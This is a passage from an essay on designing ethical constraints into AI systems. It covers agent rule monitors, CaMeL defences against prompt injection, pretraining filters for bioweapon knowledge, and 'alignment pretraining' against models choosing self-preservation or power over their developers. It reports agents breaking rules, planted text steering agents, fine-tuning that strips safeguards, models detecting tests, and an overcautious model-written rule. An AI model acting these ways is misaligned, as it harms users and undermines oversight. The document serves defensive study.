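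These tests favoured the shield, because the unshielded car and grid robots lost points for breaking the rules, and the shield mostly blocked moves that would have lowered the learner's reward anyway. The results also depended on the settings. In the larger grid world, the only version to find the best route was a shielded learner that submitted three choices and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

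### Rules for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as changing a flight booking, and software tools carry them out. Telling the model the rules is not reliable enough. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes tests designed to lead to violations, in which an agent without the rules broke them in over 98% of episodes. With the rules in its instructions, it still broke them in about 13 to 15%. A separate model trained to check proposed actions let through about 8%, while checkers without this training did little better than the agent on its own.

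Fixed rules can do the checking instead of a model. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a simple language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the language model reconsider.

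Several teams have since tested checks on customer-service agents, which must follow company rules on matters such as refunds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) and *Soteria* (2026) describe monitors that apply formal rules. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Sah, Sah and colleagues used the same language model to propose actions and to check them.

| Source and tasks | Tasks completed | Delay or computation |
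|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: harmless tasks for a robotic arm | 58.6% without the rules, 54.3% with them | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check, in runs of about 10 seconds or more |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*: airline and shop | About the same when the monitor blocked something | Running time changed by under 7%, cost by under 4% |
| *Soteria*: customer service | 50.8% with no rule broken, more than without protection | About 1 second per step with the monitor, 2.5 without |
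| Sah and colleagues: airline and shop | Under 5% with no rule broken, in most settings | 2 to 2.8 times as much text for the model to process |

With AgentSpec, the robotic arm failed at about one in 13 of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed. But it also carried out none of the hazardous instructions, whereas without AgentSpec it had followed more than half of those in some categories, such as breaking objects. The checks themselves took almost no time, although a rule that requires the user's confirmation can delay the action until the user responds.

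Soteria's monitor saved time by stopping mistaken sequences of actions before the agent had to recover from them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that checks can also increase the number of tasks completed, by blocking actions that would silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to finish. Soteria's completion figure needs some caution because tasks in which the agent broke a rule count as failures, which favours a system that enforces rules.

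Sah and colleagues' results are the exception. Their checker intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of episodes, but when it blocked something, the agents found a permitted way to finish the task at most 21% of the time. After three failed attempts in a turn, the system let the last proposal through anyway. The two models were small, and stronger ones would probably recover more often. Still, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds across the field that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself get a task done safely. It also mentions a system that completed more tasks because it replaced a forbidden action with a permitted one, much as a shield does.

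### Separating the planner from what it reads

An agent that reads emails or web pages may treat a sentence in them as an instruction, even though its user never gave one. The CaMeL design prevents this through the agent's structure. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, one language model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program. Another model reads the outside material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or an amount, but it cannot change which steps the agent takes.

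In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report that the design completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents. They do not give the score of an unprotected agent, so this figure does not show how much the protection lowers the completion rate. They say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they estimate that a job involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds. The estimate is based on the speed of GPT-4, a much older model.

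The loss of performance is clearer for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because CaMeL's planner has to work without seeing what is on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner prepare for many situations, such as a cookie notice that might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance this way. Small open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because planning ahead made up for some of their weaknesses.

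An agent can't make a complete plan in advance when its task depends on what it reads, as in "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". The system in *Trident* (2026) therefore lets a limited amount of information through. The planner never sees the email, but it can receive answers from a fixed list, such as "yes" to whether the email contains an invoice. A monitor measures these answers in bits and counts them against a budget. A second budget covers signals such as a refused action. If the two budgets add up to *n* bits, outside text can steer the agent into at most 2ⁿ different courses of action, so three bits would allow eight. Every action must also satisfy rules that an administrator set in advance.

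Computer-checked proofs show that both limits hold even if the language models misbehave. The system completed between 54% and 74% of a set of tasks that depend on outside text, even when some of that text was hostile. On average, it completed more tasks than any other protection in the comparison, including CaMeL.

### Stating the rules and predicting the results

All these designs need rules precise enough for a program to apply. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write some of AgentSpec's rules from short descriptions. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids dangerously, it banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. The researchers' own rule checked whether the object underneath could safely get wet. The model's rule for a driverless car made it stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted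 the car's following distance. In both cases, the system lost useful functions because the rule was badly written, not because safety required it. A test for whether a remark respects somebody's dignity is much harder to write than a list of things that can get wet.

Designs that look ahead also need a good enough model of the world. Winfield and colleagues programmed the position of the hole in advance, so their robot could not have responded to a new one. Their engine also predicted that the other robot would keep moving in a straight line. This worked because that robot was simple and the engine corrected its prediction twice a second. Alshiekh and colleagues think some model is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the situation.

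A program can check a refund with a small model that covers only the order, the amount and the account. Predicting what a frightened patient will do after reading a chatbot's answer is much harder, so developers who want such answers to be safe rely more on the chatbot's training.

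## Is it better to prevent a harm in design than to repair it later?

Developers can influence a chatbot's behaviour at almost any stage of its training, and they can often correct it after release. Under García-Cuesta's first principle, "preventive not remedial", they should act before any harm occurs. The usual argument for this is partly that late changes cost more money, because they mean redoing work that depended on an earlier decision. It is also that later changes cannot undo some harms, and that developers can no longer change copies of their system that other people hold.

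### Do late repairs cost more?

Software engineers have long believed that an error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. Barry Boehm made the idea famous in 1981 with a chart of what it cost to correct an error at each stage of a project. On large projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold before the software reached the customer. Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) began with the rule that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design.

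The rule that software problems are harder to fix the later they are found has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every mention of the effect back to Boehm's book or related work. The book's data came from large companies in the 1970s. The paper found only nine sources based on real projects, and in many cases the original figures were no longer available. The explanation for the rule still sounds reasonable, since changing one sentence in a list of requirements can mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and the user manual.

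They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, shopping sites and medical devices. Developers had recorded their working time in minutes and noted when each error arose and when somebody fixed it. The table gives the median time per error.

| Stage at which developers fixed the error | Error in the requirements | Error in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Author's own review, soon afterwards | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
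| Test of a single unit of code | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Test of the combined units | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Test of the whole system | 24 minutes | 13 minutes |

The only statistically significant increase in repair time in the study was for errors from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix if they remained until the first tests of the code. Repair times did not increase enormously even among the slowest repairs.

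This is good evidence against a hundredfold increase as a general law, but it does not show that delay adds no work. Repair times varied so much that even the difference between 13 and 33 minutes was not significant. The records also stop before delivery, while Boehm and Basili's rule applies to repairs made after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies also found steep increases before delivery, so some sign of them should have appeared in these records. But the projects they studied were mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and Boehm's own data showed a less steep increase for small projects.

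All 171 teams also used the Team Software Process, which requires developers to review their work at every stage. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that created the process. The teams fixed 44% of their errors before writing any code, so the study may partly show that regular early checks keep the remaining errors manageable.

Programming is often a small part of repairing an ethical problem. If a lending program has wrongly rejected thousands of people, correcting the code might take an afternoon, but finding those people and making up for their losses could take years.

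Large language models are a special case because so much of the work happens in a single pretraining run. Each model in Tice, Radmard and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took about 20,000 hours of processing on powerful H100 AI chips, though the models were small by commercial standards. A developer who later finds something dangerous in the training text may have to pay for the whole run again.

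### Releases that nobody can reverse

The case for prevention is stronger when the harm cannot be repaired. X restricted Grok too late to stop the pictures already in circulation, and a leaked medical history or a death is just as permanent.

Some AI models cannot be taken back after release. A model consists of its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can later retrain it, block certain requests or withdraw it. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a warning from the first *International AI Safety Report*, published the same year, that nobody can recall all the copies once the weights are public.

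Developers add most safeguards near the end of training, and people who download a model can remove them with a little more training. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model by technical means is therefore before release.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early has a disadvantage, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is fairly easy to change, but people do not yet know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they do, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that decision-makers should prefer options they can correct later.

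In a small example of the problem, OpenAI's engineers had to train a model before they saw that their filter for DALL·E 2 left fewer women in the pictures. If they had published the model's weights first, the correction would have reached only the people who chose to download a new version.

Governments face the same problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. Acting too early can make ineffective measures permanent, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. In both versions of the dilemma, when to act depends on how well developers can foresee the harm, how bad it would be and how much would be lost by taking an unnecessary precaution.

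### Human preferences from the start

Researchers can compare early and late action more directly in language models, by training several copies that differ only in when a safeguard is introduced. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. At the time, developers usually trained a model on almost any text and corrected its behaviour afterwards.

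The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language and personal information, such as addresses, and to write code in a standard style. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text for the relevant quality. In the most successful method, conditional training, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then gave it the "good" marker whenever it had to write something. Its average score for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

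Deleting the worst documents also led to less unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Conditional training reduced it much less, and roughly matched ordinary training in tests of language understanding, though it did worse at writing working code.

To test the effect of timing, the researchers introduced the preferences to some models only after half or 90% of ordinary training. A model trained with the preferences from the start produced about 1.3 items of personal information per thousand characters, compared with 1.8 for one that got them halfway through and 2.3 for one that got them only for the last tenth. The early method also held up better against an automated attacker, which needed ten rounds to extract as much personal information as it got from a late-trained model in one, although the attacker was still making progress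 at the end.

The comparison is flawed because the models that received preferences early also received more of them. A model that learns from marked text throughout training sees ten times as much of it as one that starts in the last tenth of training. Korbak and colleagues themselves link their result to the amount of feedback, so the experiment is clearer evidence for using a lot of feedback than for starting early.

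### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

The evidence that early action works better is stronger for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build open-weight models with little knowledge of how to make biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Because testing for real weapons knowledge would be risky, they used a public set of fairly harmless questions on related subjects, such as how viruses spread through the air.

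Their full filter had two stages. The first searched each document for words on a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed immediately. In the second stage, a classifier examined the rest to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. It used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, partly because it had so few documents to process.

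For the main part of pretraining, however, the researchers used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total. They preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through. They tried the classifier in a shorter final stage with higher-quality text, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

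The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities, which they tested with questions on general knowledge, everyday physics and reading comprehension. On the questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they assessed each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when the prompt listed all the answers together, perhaps because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests.

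The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a form of training after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training, even on ordinary encyclopedia text, quickly undid it. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous material. The researchers then trained the models on dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

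The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which is little computing in absolute terms and within the means of many amateurs. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power. The questions and documents they used, together with similar sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous documents would presumably be harder to assemble. The researchers do not know how many of these an attacker would need.

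A model whose training data was filtered can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included a summary of a relevant scientific paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model that combined it with filtering was the hardest to attack overall. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

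Filtering pretraining data works less well for preventing bad behaviour than for keeping out specific knowledge. Other teams removed offensive and harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. Being rude requires no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen insults to recognise and avoid them.

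### More precise ways to remove knowledge

Deleting an entire document from the training data because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to prevent a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology, as a stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from closely related useful knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either hid them from the model or let it read them without training it to predict them.

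The effect grew with model size. Hiding the tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents had the same effect as dividing the computation by only about 30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and showed no loss in other subjects.

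A model's lack of knowledge can itself be a hazard. When the researchers asked everyday health questions, some answers were coherent but completely wrong, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The researchers therefore trained their models to refuse medical questions. After this training, the version with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model that had lost whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So filtering does not always make a model harder to control later, though the effect may depend on how precisely engineers filter.

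In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part that engineers can remove. They reserved a small share of the parameters for biology. When the model trained on a text labelled as biology, only those parameters changed. For some of the other texts, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set those parameters to zero, which removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

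This method is less affected by labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled texts on the same subject mostly change that part too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on fewer than a million Spanish tokens.

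They also trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and measured how long it took to relearn biology. Relearning took 50 steps after an ordinary "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge at the end of training. It took 350 steps with the removable parameters, the same as after a strict filter that had also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but training needed about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

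A single training run could therefore produce a complete model for people such as biosecurity researchers and a reduced one for everybody else. This is better for full functionality than a filter, because the developer can keep a useful ability from the public without destroying it. The developer must still decide whom to trust and prevent the complete version from leaking. The models tested were also very small, and the researchers measured only how well these predicted text, so nobody yet knows how the method would work in a leading commercial model.

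### Teaching good behaviour early

Developers can also add text to pretraining data instead of removing it. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice and colleagues tested whether training a language model on these texts makes it more likely to act the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text and gave them thousands of imaginary situations, each with two possible actions. The "misaligned" action served the AI system's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. One group of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the other from textbooks. The researchers generated the added documents from the first group only, so the second tested whether any effect carried over to questions the documents weren't based on.

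| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus about 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, probably because many of the added documents showed an AI system considering the harmful action and explaining why it chose the alternative. The filtered model had hardly seen such situations. The advantage remained after the models received the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

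Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. For the version trained with good examples throughout pretraining, the score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%, while the score for following instructions did not change. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Fine-tuning for safety can also reduce ability, a loss that developers call the safety tax.

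Adding the good examples late in pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After fine-tuning, and without the special instructions, a model trained on them throughout pretraining made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining, using about a tenth as many added documents, did so 15.2% of the time. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating most of the training.

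These results come from short written questions, and a model that answers them correctly may behave differently in a long task with real tools. It is also hard to explain why, after fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Perhaps, as with insults, it is easier to train a model out of behaviour that it already recognises.

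### The cost of removing hacking knowledge

Medicine and school biology are convenient subjects for experiments, but developers of real products have to decide whether to leave out knowledge that many customers want. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

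Knowledge of hacking is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Security staff break into their employer's systems to find weak points before criminals do, and they need many of the same skills. Some of the 9.5 points are therefore a loss to legitimate users. The test score cannot show how large that loss was, or whether it affected defenders as much as attackers.

The prevention was also far from complete. Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was much better at hacking even without the material. Much of the skill probably comes from a general understanding of software, which no filter could remove without ruining the model's ability to program. Facts about a particular virus are much easier to isolate. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so it can no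 longer take back whatever ability remains. Even a partial reduction is therefore more valuable than in a model the company could still monitor, but defenders also cannot ask Moonshot to restore the missing knowledge.

### Which harms can developers prevent?

Filtering before or during pretraining is most useful against harms that depend on specialised knowledge, especially if the developer intends to publish the weights. The harm should also be serious enough to justify some loss to legitimate users, as with biological weapons. For bad habits, such as dishonesty or insults, removing every bad example is less promising. A model can learn better habits quite late in training, and this still counts as prevention if it happens before anyone can be hurt.

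Other harms depend on how people use a finished system. Developers can guess that some users will trust a medical chatbot too much, but they will not know which users, or which phrases mislead them, until they watch people use it. A trial with a small group can reveal some of this before a full release, but tests still miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

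Developers can still prepare for problems they cannot predict by keeping records, giving users an easy way to report harm and releasing a system to a few people first. Legal remedies can then help those who have been hurt. A developer who is still unsure how a model will behave has a good reason to delay publishing its weights, because after publication the developer loses most ways to correct the problems users discover.

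## When can an ethical constraint cost nothing?

Moonshot's filtering probably deprived security staff of some help with legitimate work. Good design can sometimes avoid such losses, but some constraints must reduce functionality however skilled the engineers are, even though the principle of full functionality implies that good enough design avoids this. A more exact statement of the principle and a little mathematics help identify these constraints.

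### Three meanings of full functionality

The weakest definition of full functionality requires only that a system keep all its functions. A translation program with a new filter for slurs still translates, so it meets this definition even if it becomes slower and makes more mistakes.

A stricter reading allows no loss of measured performance. In the AgentSpec tests, the rules for the robotic arm did not meet this standard, because they made the arm complete slightly fewer harmless tasks.

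Cavoukian mostly has a third reading in mind, on which the system serves every legitimate objective, and this can permit some loss of performance. For example, in *Operationalizing Privacy by Design*, Cavoukian (2012) praises a tool that removes identifying details from health records before researchers use them. The tool still distorts the data, though as little as possible. It counts as a success because the data remain good enough for research and the patients keep their privacy.

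This reading may be true by definition. Suppose an advertising company stops tracking people across the web and its revenue falls by a fifth. A defender of the principle can reply that revenue from tracking was never a legitimate objective, so nothing that matters was lost. The same reply works for any loss, so no loss could contradict the principle, and engineers cannot use it to predict what their design will sacrifice.

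Part of the answer comes from Cavoukian, who wants organisations to document all interests, spell out the desired functions and agree on how to measure them. If a company does this before it builds anything, it cannot later drop an objective because the finished system fails to meet it. This makes the principle of full functionality a prediction that could prove false.

Someone still has to list the legitimate objectives, and that list can be too generous to the company as well as too strict. *Privacy by Design is reformist* objects that designers usually accept a product's purpose and only then look for the most private way to achieve it. Its example is FLoC, Google's plan to group people with similar browsing habits so that advertisers could target the group instead of the individual. FLoC looks like progress if targeted advertising counts as a legitimate objective. In the essay's view,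 the first question should be whether people are comfortable with advertisers using their data at all.

### Why a constraint cannot improve the best option

Mathematics has most to offer on the second reading, which is about measured performance. Let *X* be all the options a designer has, *S* the options that an ethical rule permits, and *f*(*x*) the score of option *x*. Then:

max { *f*(*x*) : *x* in *S* } ≤ max { *f*(*x*) : *x* in *X* }

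The best option that an ethical constraint permits cannot be better than the best option overall, because a designer without the constraint could also choose any permitted option.

The cost of a constraint is the difference between the best score achievable without it and the best score achievable with it. The constraint costs nothing if the best option already satisfies it. If it excludes that option, the constraint is binding and has a cost unless a permitted option is equally good.

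The "restrictions" in García-Cuesta's definition of an ethical AI system are hard to reconcile with his denial that ethics and function conflict. Both can hold only if the restrictions never exclude a better way of reaching the system's goals. They would then do little except decide between equally good options. But a delivery robot needs a rule against endangering pedestrians because the fastest route sometimes endangers them.

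García-Cuesta could answer that the robot's goal was always to arrive quickly *and* safely. That is a sensible goal for a delivery robot, but it changes the objective, and the robot is still slower than it was before.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company has four designs for a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency. Accuracy is the percentage of messages the program sorts correctly, and harm is the number of patients its mistakes injure per 10,000 messages. The figures are made up.

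| Design | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 |
| B | 89.8 | 3 |
| C | 86 | 1 |
| D | 84 | 5 |

With no limit on harm, a company that cared only about accuracy would choose A. With a limit, how much accuracy it loses, if any, depends on how strict the limit is.

| Limit on harm | Best permitted design | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A | None |
| 5 | B | 0.2 points |
| 1 | C | 4 points |

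Economists call the rate at which the best achievable result worsens as a constraint is tightened its shadow price. Let *v*(*h*) be the best accuracy available when the limit on harm is *h*. If designs varied smoothly, the shadow price would be the slope of *v* at that limit, or how much accuracy the company would gain for each extra injury it allowed. The shadow price is zero when the most accurate design allowed causes less harm than the limit permits.

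With only a few designs, accuracy changes in steps, so the average loss of accuracy per injury prevented is more useful. Going from A to B prevents nine injuries and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, or about 0.02 points per injury. Going from B to C prevents two more and lowers accuracy by another 3.8 points, or 1.9 points per injury, which is about 85 times as much.

The company still has to decide whether to accept the loss of accuracy. A loss of 3.8 points means 380 more badly sorted messages in every 10,000, and most people would probably accept that to save two patients from injury. But the example shows why it isn't useful to ask whether safety reduces accuracy without stating a limit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, similarly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

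Designs A, B and C make up the trade-off frontier, because improving any of them on one count makes it worse on the other. D lies below the frontier, and *SAHOO* (2026), a paper about self-improving AI systems, calls such designs "dominated". A company that uses D can switch to B and gain 5.8 points of accuracy while injuring two fewer patients.

This is a real gain for the company, but it comes from giving up a bad design. The limit of 5 would not have forced the switch, since D already meets it, and the company could have gained 6 points by switching to A and ignoring the patients. Choosing B under the limit is a gain of 5.8 points over what the company had before, but a loss of 0.2 compared with the best it could have had. Both figures are correct, so anyone who reports that an ethical measure involved no loss should say what they compared it with.

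Now suppose that engineers invent a fifth design, E, with an accuracy of 90.5 and a harm of 2. The harm limit of 5 no longer reduces accuracy, because E is the most accurate design with or without it. The strictest limit, 1, now reduces accuracy by 4.5 points instead of 4, because it still allows only C.

### Many models are almost equally good

An ethical constraint doesn't reduce performance when a permitted option ties for best, and such ties are very common in some kinds of prediction. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods of predicting who would fail to repay a loan, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Six of the seven were between 72.0% and 73.8% accurate, and each method's results varied by about two or three percentage points from one test sample to another. The statistician Leo Breiman named the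 existence of many about equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder.

The near-equal models worked very differently. When the researchers scrambled an outside estimate of each borrower's risk, one model's errors rose by 18% and another's by only 1%. A lender with an ethical reason not to rely on that estimate could have chosen the second model with no measurable loss in performance. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit-scoring models, had noticed something similar much earlier. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), all his models with between 27 and 36 pieces of information about each borrower performed the same on the test sample, so a lender could apparently have stopped collecting nine of them.

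Some supposed conflicts may disappear in the same way. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten tensions and other interactions between ethical aims. For example, making a system more accurate may make it harder to explain. In the FICO data, however, the most accurate of the seven models was one that people could read and understand.

Ordinary training produces a single model, so engineers have to search for other good ones. Rudin and colleagues describe programs that list every good model of a simple type. One found the 1,365 best small decision trees for a set of data on criminal defendants. An engineer can then check each tree against a fairness rule and keep those that pass. This takes much more computing than training one model, but usually only minutes for simple models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) adds that regular training methods may be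 unable to find some good models.

Near ties between models are most likely when outcomes are noisy, as with loans and crime, where no model can predict much better than the rest. Most of this evidence also comes from tabular data. It would be rash to expect near ties among large language models, because a developer can't list the alternatives and each new one may cost millions to train.

### When a constraint makes the result better

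The inequality assumes that designers can find the best option and that their score measures what they want. Both assumptions are often false, and a constraint may then improve the result.

A system with limited time cannot examine every option. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which studies how much computation different ethical theories require, represents a rule by giving every forbidden action a score of minus infinity. The system then has fewer actions to search and more time to compare the permitted ones. The paper describes the time savings only as potentially large, and a rule that takes long to check could eliminate them. But in most of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, shields that blocked unsafe actions sped up reinforcement learning.

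The training data may also be misleading. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies programs that learn from records biased against a disadvantaged group. One of its cases can be illustrated with 300 loan applicants from this group whom the most accurate possible rule would accept. Of these, 200 would repay and 100 would not, so accepting them all is right twice as often as it is wrong. But if two thirds of the repayers are missing from the records, the records contain about 67 people who repaid and 100 who did not, and the program learns to reject all such applicants.

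A fairness rule called equal opportunity can correct this by requiring the program to accept the same share of creditworthy people in both groups. The records for the larger, advantaged group are accurate, and rejecting everyone in it would cause many errors, so the program has to accept people from the disadvantaged group as well. Blum and Stangl proved that, under certain conditions, the program that makes the fewest errors on the biased records while obeying the rule is also the most accurate one for the real population.

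The inequality still holds, because the constrained program makes more errors on the biased records, but those records were a poor stand-in for what the lender wanted to know. The proof assumes that creditworthy people are equally common in both groups, that the best rule makes errors at the same rate in both, that the advantaged group is large enough, and that the data are unlimited. Two related fairness rules do not work under such broad conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, provided that the most accurate model is itself fair and "robust".

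A lender cannot easily check these conditions because it usually has only the biased records. If it wrongly assumes that the two groups repay equally often, the constraint could make its predictions worse. The theorem is a reason to doubt that fairness must reduce accuracy, but finding out whether it does in a given case requires measurement.

A constraint can also help when the data are accurate but sparse. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained models to use university grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, to predict whether American law students would pass the bar exam. The data included 19,064 examples, but some combinations of grades and scores were rare, and the models learned odd patterns from them. For students with an LSAT score of 15, one model predicted a higher chance of passing with a grade average of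 2.7 than with 3.5.

The researchers then required that a higher grade or test score never count against anyone. If *z* is the grade or score and *x* is everything else, the model must satisfy *f*(*x*, *z* + *δ*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every positive *δ*. Accuracy on the training data fell from 94.93% to 94.90%, as expected from the inequality. Accuracy on new cases rose from 94.89% to 94.97%, probably because the rule kept the model from learning chance patterns in the training data.

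A rise of 0.08 points is too small to prove much, and a different sample might have shown a small fall. It is safer to conclude that the rule did not noticeably reduce performance, which was also true in the researchers' other experiments with real data. Wang and Gupta warn that the result can be worse if the test data are biased too. Suppose a company's past recruiters marked down older applicants. A model that is not allowed to penalise experience will then disagree with the recruiters more often, and its measured accuracy will fall even though it has become fairer.

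### Can invention remove a moral conflict?

The most ambitious defence of full functionality is about new designs like design E. *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel, 2012) argues that engineers can sometimes remove a moral conflict that nobody could settle well by weighing one value against another.

In an account based on the economist Timur Kuran's idea of moral overload, a person has a set of feasible options and several values, each with a minimum level that an option should reach. The options that reach every minimum form the "moral opportunity set". If this set is empty, every option violates at least one value. The usual advice is to choose the best option all things considered, but this leaves an unfulfilled duty and often a feeling of guilt, which philosophers call a moral residue.

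In the invented example, suppose the company requires an accuracy of at least 90 and a harm of at most 5. Design A is too harmful and the other three are not accurate enough, so no design meets both requirements. When design E becomes available, it meets both.

Van den Hoven and colleagues describe a couple who have promised to go to their new neighbours' party but also have to look after their baby and can't find a babysitter. In ancient Greece they would have had to break one obligation, but a baby monitor lets them meet both. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus held that people have a duty to arrange their lives so that their obligations do not conflict. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that engineers share in this duty because they can change what is possible.

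Cavoukian's best examples fit this argument. Ontario's casinos let problem gamblers put themselves on a list of people to keep out. An ordinary face-recognition system could enforce the list but might collect the facial data of millions of other visitors. The system Cavoukian describes uses encryption and is designed to collect facial data only from gamblers who have signed up. She would say that a manager who accepted a trade-off at the start would never have looked for this system. People who believe that a conflict is unavoidable have little reason to search for a solution, which is probably the strongest point in favour of rejecting trade-offs as "often being unnecessary".

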